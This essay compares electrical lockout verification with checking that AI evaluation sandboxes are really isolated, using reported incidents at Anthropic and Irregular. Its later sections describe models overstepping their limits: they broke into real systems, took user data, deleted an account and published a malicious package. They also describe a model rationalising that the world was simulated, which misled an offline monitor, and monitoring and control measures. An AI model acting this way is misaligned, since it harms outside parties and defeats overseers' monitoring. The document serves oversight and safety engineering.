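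The proxy needs its own test. After the case of the attacker's key, Anthropic changed Cowork so that requests to Anthropic's API pass only if they include the virtual machine's own session token. To check this rule, the tester sends one request with the session token, which the proxy should allow, and another with a dummy key from a different account, which it should reject. The dummy key has to be valid, because the API would reject an invented key even if the proxy let it through, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the proxy had blocked it.

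## Who checks, and what makes a check independent

If the engineer who built the sandbox also wrote the list of routes to test and forgot about IPv6, a tester can run every probe correctly and still miss an open route. A second tester with the same list would miss it too, so a second check is useful only if it can catch what the first one misses.

Independent verification is a check whose result does not depend on the evidence, instrument, person or organisation behind the original claim. A check can be independent in one of these respects but not the others. The examples in the table are inferences from practice in the two fields.

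| What is independent | On a switchboard | In a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Measuring the conductor instead of reading the tag | Sending a message to a listener instead of reading the network policy |
| Instrument | A second meter | A probe built from different software |
| Person | Someone who did not open the disconnect | Someone who did not configure the network |
| Organisation | An inspector from outside the company | An evaluator that neither trained the model nor built the environment |

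A check probably benefits most from independent evidence. In British Columbia, workers fitted two locks to an open air valve and a supervisor approved them. Having a second person didn't help, because nobody looked at the valve. *Information Notice No. 84-51* (1984), a warning from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to power-plant operators, describes a similar failure at the Rancho Seco plant in 1982. Staff filled in log entries for safety equipment without making sure they were accurate. The plant ran for 29 hours with a broken diesel generator and for 66 hours with a broken injection pump, and the control room didn't know about either. A second person who reviewed only the log would probably have found nothing wrong.

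Two people can also rely on the same faulty instrument. The US Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), written for the contractors that run the department's facilities, warns that a failed sensor or display can make a panel light show the wrong valve position. Some of these faults have gone unnoticed for a long time. The guide's preferred check is for the verifier to go to the valve and try to turn it in the closed direction, which is possible only if the valve is open. Software testers have the same problem when they share a script. Ten people could run Aident AI's script on a machine without curl, and all ten would record a block.

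### Where the rules demand a second person

OSHA's lockout rule makes the authorized employee responsible for verifying isolation. That employee can be the same person who opened the disconnect and fitted the lock, and OSHA doesn't generally require anyone else to repeat the check. Oregon OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator, counts anyone who verifies isolation as an authorized employee, including a colleague who takes the meter reading.

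Nuclear regulators ask for more. Before the Three Mile Island accident, staff had left feedwater valves in the wrong position, and in 1980 the NRC told plants to revise their procedures so that a second person would verify such work. It wants two qualified people to work independently and each sign for the result. The second person should also check the tags, unless doing so would involve significant radiation exposure.

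In April 1983, an operator at the Turkey Point plant was told to check that the valves on some new steam lines were shut and to hang tags on them. The operator tagged the older lines instead, and with those valves closed, two of the plant's three auxiliary feedwater pumps could not run. The third was already out of service for maintenance. The same operator noticed the mistake five days later. A second person who traced the lines separately might have found it the same day.

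In its lockout guide, the US Department of Energy (DOE) recommends that every lockout be independently verified by people who took no part in isolating the equipment or fitting the locks. It also recommends that those who will do the work check their own protection. DOE now lists its 1993 verification guide as archived, but *Conduct of Operations* (2026), a DOE order approved in August, still requires operators of the department's nuclear facilities to specify which systems and situations need independent verification and how to do it.

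An electrician working on a pump motor has a strong personal reason to test properly, which may be why one careful person is often enough. The NRC argues for a second check at nuclear plants because even the best operators sometimes make mistakes, and some mistakes have extreme consequences. A sandbox resembles a nuclear plant more than a pump motor in this respect, so the two-person rule seems the better one to copy.

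To keep the second person's judgment separate, the DOE guide says the verifier should arrive later and work through the procedure alone. Someone who watches an operator read the procedure, find the label and turn the switch will naturally assume that the operator did it correctly. The guide lets the verifier watch only when a separate check is impossible, as with tightening bolts in a particular order. A network closure can be checked separately, because a tester can probe the network afterwards.

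DOE advises the verifier to use the same drawings, checklists and labels as the person who placed the tags, which weakens the check. The verifier will catch a misread drawing, but if the drawing omits a supply, both people will miss it. For an electrician, the voltage test can catch some of these omissions. For a sandbox, the second tester could write their own list of routes before seeing the first tester's.

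DOE also tells verifiers not to correct what they find. A disagreement might be the verifier's own mistake, so the verifier stops and informs a supervisor, who checks the equipment to settle the question. A sandbox tester who closes an open route has done the engineer's job, so someone else should test the repair. A supervisor would also make it harder to dismiss a warning. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use longer than they should have been. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

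### Personal locks and the lockbox

When many people work on one machine, putting everyone's lock on every disconnect becomes impractical. So in a group lockout, one authorized employee locks each disconnect and puts the keys in a shared lockbox. Nobody can reach the keys until the last worker has removed their personal lock from the box.

OSHA (2021) considered an arrangement for protecting three workers who were replacing a pump. A plant employee locked out the energy sources and put the keys in a box in the control room. The crew's supervisor verified the isolation and locked the box, and the three workers relied on the supervisor's lock. OSHA found that this broke the lockout rule even if the supervisor kept a written log of the workers and accounted for all of them before removing the lock. The log would not prevent the supervisor from opening the box too early.

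The second arrangement complied. The supervisor again locked the control-room box, but put the key to that lock in a second box beside the pump. Each worker checked that the pump had no energy and put a lock on the second box. The supervisor could not get the key back until all three had finished, and the plant employee could not restore power until the supervisor had opened the first box.

OSHA is less strict about who verifies. For complex jobs, OSHA (1999) lets the employer appoint a "primary authorized employee" to verify isolation for a group. The other workers don't have to repeat the check, as OSHA (2023) confirmed, but the employer must tell them they may. According to OSHA (2002), each worker "has the right, and must be given the opportunity," to take part. Those who choose to verify do so after attaching their own locks, presumably so that nobody can restore the power between the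 check and the work.

The company that wrote to OSHA in 1999 also asked whether workers at a power plant could just review the test results at a briefing and confirm that the box was locked. OSHA replied that this was insufficient. It requires someone to verify each isolating device, and a locked box does not show that anyone has done so.

### A laboratory's model in a contractor's sandbox

Anthropic supplied the models and Irregular supplied the environments, but neither company knew that the environments were open. It is also unclear who held the equivalent of a lock, control over who can open a route during a run. A contractor that runs the network has that control by default, so the laboratory is in the same position as the three workers who relied on their supervisor's lock.

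The two companies could build something closer to a lockbox, although this design is an inference and neither has described one. The contractor's engineers would close the routes and configure the network so that any change needed both companies' approval. The laboratory's own staff would then send a probe from inside the sandbox to a listener they controlled. If nothing arrived, and only then, the laboratory would release the API key that allowed the model to run.

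Withdrawing the key to the model is a useful form of lockout because the agent can't take another step without the model. The laboratory can do this at any moment, from its own offices, without the contractor's help. But it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. For example, the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published would have stayed in the public library after the model stopped.

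DOE's lockout guide covers visitors, such as vendors, who need protection but don't know how to isolate the equipment. A qualified operator helps install the lockout, then places it under the visitor's control. This is a sensible division of work because the operator knows how to isolate the equipment and the visitor has a reason to be careful. In an AI test, the strangers who need protection can't control the isolation themselves, so somebody has to do it for them. The laboratory is a better choice than the contractor alone, but it also wants its results quickly, so an outside evaluator with no interest in the deadline would be better still.

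### The arithmetic of a shared mistake

DOE justifies a second check by pointing out that two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. This argument depends on the checks being independent. If two independent checks each have a 10% chance of missing an open route, both will miss it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that there is also a 2% chance of something that blinds both checks at once, such as an incomplete list of routes. Call this chance c, and call each check's own chance of missing the route p. Both checks fail if the common cause occurs, and otherwise they fail only if each misses the route separately:

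c + (1 − c)p² = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.030

The chance that both miss is about 3%, three times what it would be if the checks were independent. The values of c and p are only illustrative, but they are useful for comparing ways to improve the result.

| Arrangement | c | p | Chance that every check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checks with nothing in common | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Two checks with a common cause | 0.02 | 0.1 | 3.0% |
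| The same, with a third similar check | 0.02 | 0.1 | 2.1% |
| Two checks, each half as likely to miss | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.2% |
| Two checks, with the common cause half as likely | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.0% |

About two thirds of the 3% comes from the common cause, so adding more checks of the same kind can never bring the total below 2%. Halving the common cause helps slightly more than hiring a third tester or making both testers twice as reliable, and it may only require someone to spend an hour writing a separate list of routes.

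### Monitors that accepted the model's argument

After the incidents, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught them. One set, the offline monitors, are programs that review a run after it ends. They read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes between actions, for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the one in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package. The model had written repeatedly that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

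The monitor was a separate program, independent in roughly the way a second person is, but it relied on the model's description of the situation, which was wrong. An electrician makes the same kind of check by asking a colleague whether the circuit is dead and accepting a confident explanation.

Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that what the reviewer saw mattered more than who the reviewer was. The researchers took the tool outputs Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them to fresh copies of the same model, one at a time, without the earlier reasoning. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system, even though a copy of the same model is hardly an independent reviewer.

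Other safeguards did better. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. The cyber classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and the classifiers from Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. These results are for known incidents, which are an easier test than new ones. Testers also switch off the cyber classifiers to measure a model's hacking ability.

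A network log would have been useful here because a connection to a public address looks the same in the log however the model interprets it. But if one monitor reads both the log and the model's reasoning, it might still disregard the log because of the reasoning. It seems safer to add a simple rule that stops the run whenever a supposedly closed sandbox contacts a public address, regardless of the model's explanation.

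### A search that left out the right transcripts

Anthropic's first review, in July, covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of runs in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. The company used AI agents to search them because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed other transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained the fourth incident, from January.

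More reviewers would not have helped if they had all worked from the transcripts in the first review. Those transcripts did not include the January incident, so even a perfect reading would have had no chance of finding it. In the formula's terms, the choice of transcripts was a common cause of failure in every later check.

Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. METR's involvement helped even before METR had analysed anything, because Anthropic had to gather the records again.

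Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and records from training. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

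The wider search no longer depended on anyone's belief about which environments were connected, so its evidence was much more independent. It also found the four known incidents again, which was a small positive control. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. Another limit is that the reviewer was Claude, the same family of models as the subject. But Claude did flag the Mythos 5 incident this time, so that model's argument about a simulation didn't mislead every automated reader.

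### What Anthropic asks of its partners

Anthropic admits that its security work in the spring missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it usually only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. On 31 August, it asked outside testers to commit to the practices listed in the table.

| Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|
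| Isolation | A hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, one connection to the model's API, keys kept outside, and verification before every evaluation |
| Exceptions | If a test needs the internet, the partner and Anthropic first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope |
| Trial escape | The model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision |
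| Solvable tasks | The partner confirms that the challenge has a solution |
| Scope | The prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions |
| Monitoring | A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's thinking, actions and network traffic, alerts a human to any violation and ends the run |

The practices apply in full to hacking evaluations that partners run with their own sandboxes, agents or controlling software. Customers who use models with the normal safeguards are exempt. Anthropic has resumed outside evaluations on these terms.

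Together, these practices are a large improvement on relying on the configuration alone. The monitoring is particularly valuable because it continues after the first check and can draw on different evidence. But the practices don't specify who should verify the sandbox, or whether that person must measure the network instead of reading its settings. A partner could comply by having the engineer who built the environment read the configuration file.

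The partner also carries out most of the work. If its staff misunderstand which connections should be closed, that one mistake may lead them to configure the sandbox wrongly, test the wrong routes and give the monitor the wrong scope. Irregular's plan to agree each test's setup and assumptions with its customers should make this less likely. A probe sent by the laboratory would catch some of the mistakes that remain.

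### What an outside reviewer gets to see

In September, Anthropic announced that METR would independently investigate all four incidents. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in November, but a news search in early December found no METR report on the incidents.

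METR has since published two other reviews of Anthropic's work, and they show how much an outside organisation can depend on the company it is reviewing. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but had no evidence of their own to test its facts. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. The reviewers had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced broader access for outside evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

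The reviewers for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw much more but could publish less. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. This is a reasonable compromise because readers at least know where they are relying on METR's word.

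An investigation of an open sandbox should need fewer such removals, because details of a finished test's network settings and when anyone checked them seem unlikely to help a competitor build a better model.

Irregular has also promised an open white paper on running these evaluations safely, including standards for internet access. It could be more useful than another company's general advice, because Irregular knows how its own controls failed. But Irregular would still be reporting on its own environments, so METR's access to the transcripts would remain valuable.

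### Who can compel a check

US employers must have their workers verify isolation, and OSHA can cite the employer if a worker doesn't. SAFTENG's trade blog post *Steam belongs in our line break program* reproduces a citation that OSHA issued to a company after maintenance on a boiler's water supply. OSHA alleged that the authorized employee did not verify isolation before starting work, and that the company's procedure had no steps for testing whether pressure and heat were at a safe level. OSHA had already cited the company under the same standard, in a case that became final in 2019.

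In 1984 the NRC reported that many of its more serious enforcement actions since Three Mile Island involved events that proper independent verification could have prevented. Legal force had not been enough to make the practice reliable. Four years after the NRC introduced the requirement, its inspectors were still finding plants whose verification programmes needed substantial improvement, and some plants had not adequately defined "independent verification".

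Anthropic's practices began as a request, but by September the company described them as requirements that partners must meet before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic can enforce them by withholding the models, a serious penalty for a company whose business is testing them. This gives partners a reason to comply, but only if Anthropic finds out when they don't. This arrangement also leaves Anthropic to enforce the practices on itself.

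DOE has a similar relationship with the companies that run its nuclear sites. Its order applies to them through their contracts, and they must pass applicable requirements on to their subcontractors. DOE also assigns its own representatives to monitor how each contractor operates. Anthropic's practices include no equivalent inspector at Anthropic or its partners.

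## How long a check stays valid

An inspector who finds a sandbox closed at 9 a.m. can't know whether it will still be closed at noon. Similarly, a zero reading on an electrician's meter applies only to the second or two that the probes touch the conductor, while the work may take all afternoon.

A reading is reliable for longer than that only if something keeps the state from changing. On a switchboard, the meter shows that the conductor is dead and the lock keeps it dead. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), workers therefore need a lock or tag as well as a reading of zero before they start. A lock alone isn't enough either, since it may be holding a valve open, as it did in British Columbia.

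According to an OSHA enforcement directive, available from the North Carolina Department of Labor, personal locks give each worker control over the energy. The workers who depend on the check therefore decide when they no longer need it.

### What holds a sandbox closed

The closest software equivalent of the lock is probably to revoke everyone's permission to change the network rules until the evaluation ends. This is weaker than a padlock because an administrator can usually restore the permission in seconds, an automated script may have its own permission, and the cloud provider can change the underlying network.

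A team that can't prevent changes to the firewall rules can still detect them by recording a hash of the rules file at the time of the check and comparing it with a hash computed later. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and in practice any edit to the file produces a different code.

In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to a much larger system, its production training environments, for about a month because new environments were arriving faster than it could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and required each repaired one to pass certification again before another training run. The freeze was a response to cheating and misconfiguration, not to internet access, but it shows how disruptive such a broad freeze can be.

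Changes outside the sandbox can make a check out of date. An engineer may confirm today that a fictional company's name matches no real website, and a stranger may register that name tomorrow. Irregular now wants to review names before each run and continuously, because people keep creating new domains. A team could avoid much of this work by registering the domain itself. It could also use an address ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it, although a model might then more easily guess that the company is fictional.

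### When electricians test again

The electrical rules mostly require a new check when certain events occur. The exception is that the lockout rule requires continued verification where stored energy can build up again.

Sometimes a crew has to restore power halfway through a job, for example to see whether a motor turns the right way. OSHA requires them to clear away tools, move everyone out of the area and remove the locks before they energise the machine. Before work resumes, they have to repeat the whole isolation procedure, including verification, so the earlier check no longer counts. A team that briefly opens a sandbox to the network to install software could likewise stop the agent first, then repeat every check after closing the connection.

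OSHA also requires an orderly transfer of protection between shifts. J. J. Keller describes a handover for when one shift leaves before the next arrives. The outgoing worker removes their lock and hangs a tag saying that nobody has re-energised the machine. The incoming worker verifies that this is still true, removes the tag and fits a new lock. Fitting the lock before verifying would be safer, because otherwise someone could close the disconnect after the worker has verified but before the lock is on.

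NFPA 70E has required a new voltage test when circuit conditions change or when a job has been "left unattended". EFCOG's *Electrical Safety Position/Guidance Paper 2016-02* (2016) interprets a job as unattended when the lock has been removed, whether or not the worker is there. An electrician can therefore leave a verified lockout in place, go to lunch and resume work without retesting, but has to retest after removing the lock, even without leaving the panel.

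EFCOG's *Test Before Touch Voltage Testing* (2024) is more cautious. It recommends testing again after a long absence, a shift change or a possible change in the circuit, even with the lockout in place, and when work moves to a junction box that nobody tested the first time. But it doesn't require gloves or arc-rated clothing for these tests, on the grounds that someone has already confirmed the system is safe. That reasoning is weak for a box nobody has tested, where keeping the gloves on seems wiser.

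OSHA also requires employers to have the lockout procedure itself inspected at least once a year by an authorized employee who doesn't use it. According to Phillips, the 2027 edition of NFPA 70E keeps the one-year limit for individual procedures but allows three years between audits of the overall lockout programme. An audit may reveal that workers have stopped testing, but it can't make any reading valid for longer.

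### A tester built into the panel

Frequent checks are more practical if they are quick. A permanently mounted absence-of-voltage tester is wired to the conductors inside an electrical enclosure and has a button on the outside. Panduit says a manual test takes 10 to 20 minutes and a test with its device takes 10 seconds. These are the manufacturer's figures, but a large time saving is plausible because nobody has to open the enclosure or approach a conductor that may be live.

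According to Panduit's *VeriSafe 2.0 Absence of Voltage Tester (AVT) Instruction Manual* (2022), when a worker presses the button, the device checks its own circuits against a known voltage, measures the voltage between phases and from each phase to ground, and confirms that its leads are touching the conductors. If every check succeeds and every voltage is below 3 volts, a green light comes on for five seconds.

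The self-check follows the live-dead-live pattern. In the original model, according to Panduit's *VeriSafe AVT Knowledge Base* (2018), the battery supplies a test voltage above the 3-volt threshold. The device feeds this voltage into its detection circuits before and after measuring the conductors, and two independent circuits must detect it each time.

The device can also detect a bad contact, which a handheld meter would show as zero volts. It has two leads on each conductor and checks that they are electrically connected through the metal. If either lead has come loose, the green light stays off.

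Poor wiring can make this check unreliable. If both leads share a fuse and it blows, the leads stay connected to each other but not to the conductor, and the tester could show green on a live circuit. Panduit therefore warns against sharing a fuse. It also tells installers to check the tester with the circuit dead, then live, then dead again. The green light should appear only when the circuit is dead. Installers must repeat this procedure whenever someone changes the electrical system.

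Even a correctly wired tester checks for voltage only at the point where its leads connect. It wouldn't detect a separate supply to a motor's heater, and each panel where people work needs its own tester. The tester doesn't replace the lock either. Panduit rates the original model at no more than about one dangerous failure in 10 million hours of operation, but even a perfectly reliable reading wouldn't stop someone from closing the disconnect a minute later.

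NFPA 70E accepts a mounted tester in place of a portable one if it meets the UL 1436 product standard and passes a check on a known source before and after the measurement. Panduit reports that the committee has ruled out a cheaper alternative, a portable meter used with protected test points on the door. *Permanently installed absence of voltage testers* (The Daily Reporter, 2026) reports that some companies still have workers use a portable tester before touching anything. This seems sensible where a panel has several supplies, since the worker can test the exact part they are about to touch.

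### What changes between the check and the run

A switchboard may stay the same for years, but a team may create, use and delete a sandbox within a day. The machines in an evaluation usually start from an image, a stored template of their software and files, and both the image and its surroundings change. The consequences in the table are inferences.

| Change after the check | What could go wrong |
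|---|---|
| Someone rebuilds the image | New software opens a connection that the old version didn't |
| A new machine starts on demand | It runs before its network rules take effect |
| Someone edits a rule | A permission meant for another project opens this sandbox too |
| Someone updates a shared proxy | The proxy reaches more destinations than before |
| A stranger registers a domain | The fictional target's name now leads to a real company |

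A machine's security settings can change even if it stays offline. In December 2026, SANS, a security training organisation, published a white paper on measuring how Windows updates alter these settings on machines cut off from other networks.

One good check at the start would probably have found the open connection at Irregular, and no published account attributes it to drift. Anthropic said in July that validating every access path before the evaluations and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The reason to repeat the check is that next time something could change after the first one.

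### Three schedules

A team could test the sandbox once when it designs the evaluation, again before every evaluation, or continuously while the agents run.

| Schedule | What it would miss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Once per design | Every later change | A few hours, once |
| Before every evaluation | Changes during the evaluation, and faults in machines that start later | Minutes if automated, plus delay when a test fails |
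| Continuously during runs | Openings that close again between probes | Engineering work, extra traffic and interrupted runs |

Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that some change reopens a route, and that it stays open until a test finds it. If the team last tested the design 180 days ago, the chance that a route is now open is

1 − 0.99^180 ≈ 0.84,

or 84%. If it tests at the start of a three-day evaluation, the chance of an opening by the end is about 3%. Probing every ten minutes doesn't reduce that 3%, but it limits each opening to about ten minutes. The 1% is only illustrative. A team that rarely edits its rules would do better on all three schedules.

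Testing before every evaluation is therefore a large improvement for little money, and Anthropic now asks its partners to do it. But one evaluation can contain thousands of runs, and each run may start on a new machine. Irregular calls for revalidation "before each run", which is much more work if people do it by hand. At 3,000 runs in 72 hours, a run starts roughly every 86 seconds. A ten-minute manual check of each would take 500 hours. A 20-second automatic check would use about 17 hours of machine time, spread over many machines in parallel.

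Testing a sample of the machines would save time, but it is only likely to find common faults. If one machine in 1,000 starts without its network rules, testing 20 has about a 2% chance of finding a faulty one. The 2024 edition of NFPA 70E settled a similar question for electricians by adding "at each point of work" to its rule on voltage testing. Brainfiller, Phillips's training company, explains that electricians therefore can't rely on a reading from the equipment upstream.

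Long runs strengthen the case for continuous probing. The longest of the runs that went wrong at Anthropic lasted 34 hours, so a check made at launch would have been more than a day old by the end.

A continuous probe is still a warning device. OSHA's directive says the agency never intended warnings to replace isolation and personal locks, because they leave workers to notice the danger and escape. In a case about General Motors, a review commission and a federal appeals court held that the lockout rule didn't apply, because restarting each machine took 8 to 12 steps, which would have alerted the workers in time to get clear. OSHA thinks this decision misreads the rule. Even by that reasoning, a probe would be a poor substitute for isolation, because an agent could use an open route within seconds and the strangers at risk would get no warning.

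Probes can also interfere with the test, because an agent may notice their traffic and behave differently, or find the listener's address. Anthropic's classifier monitors the agent instead, and is meant to block the action, end the task and alert a human if the agent unexpectedly obtains internet access. It acts only once an agent tries to use a route, so it works best alongside the probes.

### Making the launch depend on the check

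A passed test gives no protection if the team then runs the agent somewhere else. The following procedure, inferred from the electrical practice, makes the result valid only for one machine and one period. It uses the open-closed-open test for each route.

1. Start the machine that will run the agent, with its final rules and tools but no access to the model.
2. Record hashes of the image, the network rules and the list of tools.
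3. Probe every listed route from that machine.
4. If every result is as expected, have a launch program outside the sandbox issue a pass that contains the hashes and expires after, say, 15 minutes.
5. Release the model's API key only if the pass is still valid and the hashes still match.

The hashes and the probes catch different problems. A changed hash reveals an edit to this sandbox's own files, even if the edit hasn't opened anything yet. A probe can detect a change to a proxy or cloud firewall elsewhere, which wouldn't alter the hashes.

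The launch program has to treat a missing result as a failure. Panduit's mounted tester is a good model. Its outputs, which engineers can connect to a control system, are active only while the green light is on. If the battery dies, the control system receives no signal and can keep the equipment locked. A launch program that checked only for alarms would start the agent even if the probe had crashed.

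The probes continue while the agent is running. If a message reaches the listener, the program should withdraw the model's key and cut the machine's network connection. If it only withdrew the key, any programs the agent had already started could keep sending traffic.

A failed control reading is less serious, so the program can pause the run, repeat the test and continue if it passes. Ending the run after every failed reading would be wasteful. A 34-hour run with a probe every ten minutes has 204 tests, and if one test in 1,000 fails by chance, about 18% of such runs would have at least one false alarm.

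Regular probes also limit how much a team must review after a failure. Suppose the 14:20 probe finds the route closed, an engineer edits a rule at 14:23, and the 14:30 probe finds it open. The team can start by examining what the agents did after 14:20. Anthropic had no such starting point for Irregular's machines, and had to search months of transcripts to find out when its models had been online.

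## What can be seen in a switch room and in a software system

Electricians can't see voltage, even though the visible switches, cables and locks make a switch room seem easier to check than a computer network. A live copper bar looks exactly like a dead one, so electricians carry meters.

An electrician can see the equipment that controls the voltage, but not the voltage itself. Some disconnects have a window that shows the air gap between the blades and the contacts. The worker's lock hangs on a device they have identified, the key is in their pocket, and the work happens at one panel. These cues help the worker catch mistakes, such as a handle that moved without its blades, but a worker can have all of them and still touch a live heater wire.

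### An indicator light on the disconnect

In 2012, OSHA told a safety consultant that an indicator permanently wired to a disconnect could not count as verification under either the lockout rule or subpart S. The indicator the consultant had asked about had one lead on each of the three phases and a fourth on neutral or ground, and its LEDs would light up whenever any phase was live. OSHA said that such an indicator, if properly installed and maintained, might at most serve as a redundant sign that the disconnect was open.

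According to OSHA, verification requires an "affirmative step" by the worker. A worker can see that someone has moved the handle and that the flywheel has stopped, but in most cases only a test instrument or a deliberate attempt to start the machine will show that the energy is cut off.

The indicator was also in the wrong place. It sensed voltage at the disconnect, but backfeed could energize the parts further along the circuit that the worker would touch. If someone locked out the wrong circuit, its LEDs would correctly go dark while the worker opened the cover of a live circuit. OSHA therefore generally doesn't accept a test made away from the parts people will touch.

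Another weakness, which OSHA did not raise, is that the device indicated safety by leaving its LEDs unlit. It had a spare set in case an LED burned out, but a loose lead would presumably darken both sets. Panduit's mounted tester avoids this problem because it indicates safety with a green light.

A green "network disabled" badge on a dashboard that only repeats a setting gives about as much evidence of isolation as the indicator LEDs in a switch room. It would be stronger evidence if it came on only after a control probe had arrived, a probe from the agent's own machine had failed to arrive, and a second control probe had arrived.

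### What a sandbox doesn't have

A sandbox has no single panel to inspect. The rules that isolate it may be spread over the container's settings, the host's firewall, the cloud provider's rules and a proxy that another team runs. In one of the incidents at Irregular, according to Anthropic, the agent could reach the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, which had their own access. Someone who examined only the agent's starting machine would have missed this route.

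Isolating a software system leaves no visible gap. When an engineer removes a network route, a line disappears from a table. A tester can print the table, but then has to trust the program that prints it.

Holding the key is also less reassuring in a software system. Someone has to get hold of a padlock key to copy it, but they can copy a digital key from anywhere it is stored. The original stays in place, so its holder can't tell whether anyone else has a copy.

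The last difference matters most for agents. A real web server and a simulated one can run the same software and send the same replies. Designers of hacking exercises commonly add realistic details to measure what a model could do in a real setting, as Anthropic explained in July. An electrician has to check whether a conductor is live, but rarely has to check whether the switchboard is a replica.

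### Reading the rules and measuring the network

Software has some advantages over a switchboard. An electrical drawing only describes the wiring, and the two can come to differ over the years. A network configuration is closer to the wiring, because programs read it and build the network from it. Engineers can search it, compare it with last week's version and check each edit before it takes effect. Anthropic uses software to review changes to its infrastructure code in this way. Networks can also keep logs, and a tester can repeat a probe thousands of times without wearing arc-rated protective clothing.

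A program can also work out which routes the rules allow. Suppose a sandbox may connect to a build server, the build server may connect to a file store, and the file store may connect to the internet. An engineer who reviews these permissions one at a time might approve all three. The program starts at the sandbox and follows the permitted connections until it finds no new machines. It would report that the sandbox can reach the internet in three steps.

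The same method works for accounts. An account may lack permission to read a password but be allowed to take on a role that can read it.

Analyzing the network's rules can cover far more possible connections than probing can. IPv4, the older internet address system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, each with 65,535 usable TCP ports, or about 280 trillion combinations. At a million probes a second, trying them all would take about nine years. A program that reads the rules can check every combination at once by showing that no rule permits a connection to any of them.

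But the program analyses the network that the rules describe. If nothing enforces a Kubernetes policy, the program will still find the sandbox closed, even though a single probe would get out. OSHA's distinction between looking and testing applies here. Reading the configuration shows which steps someone took to isolate the sandbox, but it takes a test to show whether they worked.

| | Analysing the configuration | Probing the running system |
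|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every destination the rules govern | Only the destinations tried |
| Earliest use | Before the machine exists | After the machine has started |
| False "closed" | The network ignores a rule, or a route is missing from the files | The probe is broken, or nobody tried the open route |
| False "open" | A permitted machine wouldn't actually pass traffic on | A proxy accepts a connection that goes nowhere |

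In Anthropic's supervised trial escape, the model analyses the sandbox's configuration before it tries to get out. This order is sensible for ordinary probes too, because the analysis can supply the list of routes to try.

### What four models made of a live network

An agent may spend a day or more inside a network, which might give it a good chance to notice that a connection is real. The incidents at Irregular allow a comparison between models, because the correct answer about the connection was the same each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines what evidence each model found and how it interpreted that evidence.

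| Model | Evidence that the systems were real | Stated conclusion | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | A stranger's machine, with one person's private information | Part of the exercise | Broke in, after failing to abort the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A live website with 433 users | Real, but part of the exercise | Took user data and deleted an account |
| Internal research model | Genuine security certificates, later a real company's name | A sealed replica of the internet, later real | Broke into one company's systems, then stopped |
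| Claude Mythos 5 | Genuine certificates, bot protection on a public site | A simulation | Published a malicious package |

Early on, Mythos 5 came close to concluding that it was on the real internet. When it tried to register with the public software library, it wrote that the site's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At its next step it dismissed the idea. It did not recognise the authorities behind the sites' security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the year on the systems' clocks, correctly set to 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment.

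Anthropic later showed these tool outputs, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly made that judgment only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It treated what it saw as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and ignored the question of whether the system was real in the rest.

The model's answers also grew less accurate as evidence accumulated. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan to publish the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online, around action 1,400.

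The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm, they asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it then said it was certain that everything was simulated, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

The internal research model put more effort into checking. After its target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) testing whether the internet it had found was real. Some evidence pointed to a simulation, such as replies that seemed too fast and a well-known public file store that was missing. But separate copies of the model judged 66% of the observations to be signs of a real system, compared with only 31% for the model in the run. In 75% of replays of this stretch, the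 model again concluded that the internet was simulated, so the original error was not a fluke.

One possible reason is that many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, which the company suggests may bias models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. It did not find a definite root cause.

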